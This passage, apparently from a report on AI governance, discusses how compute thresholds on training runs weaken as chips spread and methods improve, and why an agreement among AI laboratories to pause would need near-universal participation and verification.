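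Setting the limit is difficult because its effect depends on how well people use their chips. The critic tried to estimate how many runs of 10²⁶ operations the world's chips could support. An American executive order of October 2023 had used that figure as a threshold for reporting to the government. He thought one such run would occupy about 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips for a month, so one year's sales could support 12 runs a year. Another participant, working from the speed of a real training run, estimated that a run would need 15,000 chips for 150 days. On that estimate, the same 2 million chips could complete about 320 runs a year.

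A fixed limit also becomes weaker as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then after four years a developer who stays just below the limit could train a model that would have needed 64 times as much compute at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit even though people already owned a great many chips, which the critic compared to trying to control nuclear weapons after every corner shop sold plutonium.

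People who expect a single decisive insight have the strongest objection to limits on large data centres. If Byrnes is right, somebody could build superintelligence with far less compute than today's laboratories use. The limits would then slow visible companies without stopping a small, hidden team. They might even help that team if researchers who could no longer get enough chips began looking for methods that needed fewer. Whether this danger is acceptable depends on how likely such a method is, and most AI safety researchers consider Byrnes's scenario extremely unlikely.

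### Agreements among all projects

If many projects are close together, none can slow down safely unless the others do too. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he answered "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange along with Amodei's reply that he would prefer it too, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei published an essay in September calling on AI companies to slow down.

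Axios describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would keep racing even if it knew the others had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that this happens when the danger is small compared with the profits. When the danger is large enough, each company would stop if it trusted the others to stop too. Hassabis's answer fits the second case. If he meant it, companies might keep an agreement they could verify, even without heavy penalties.

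The strongest objection is that an agreement has to include almost everyone. Open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on most measures. If just the leading American companies stopped, the followers would probably pass them within a year or two, even if progress slowed once there was nobody ahead to copy. Chinese developers would therefore have to take part, and inspectors would need a way to check what each laboratory was training. Chips would be the easiest thing to count, so an agreement would share the main weakness of hardware limits, which is that they could miss a team nobody had heard of even if they bound every known laboratory.
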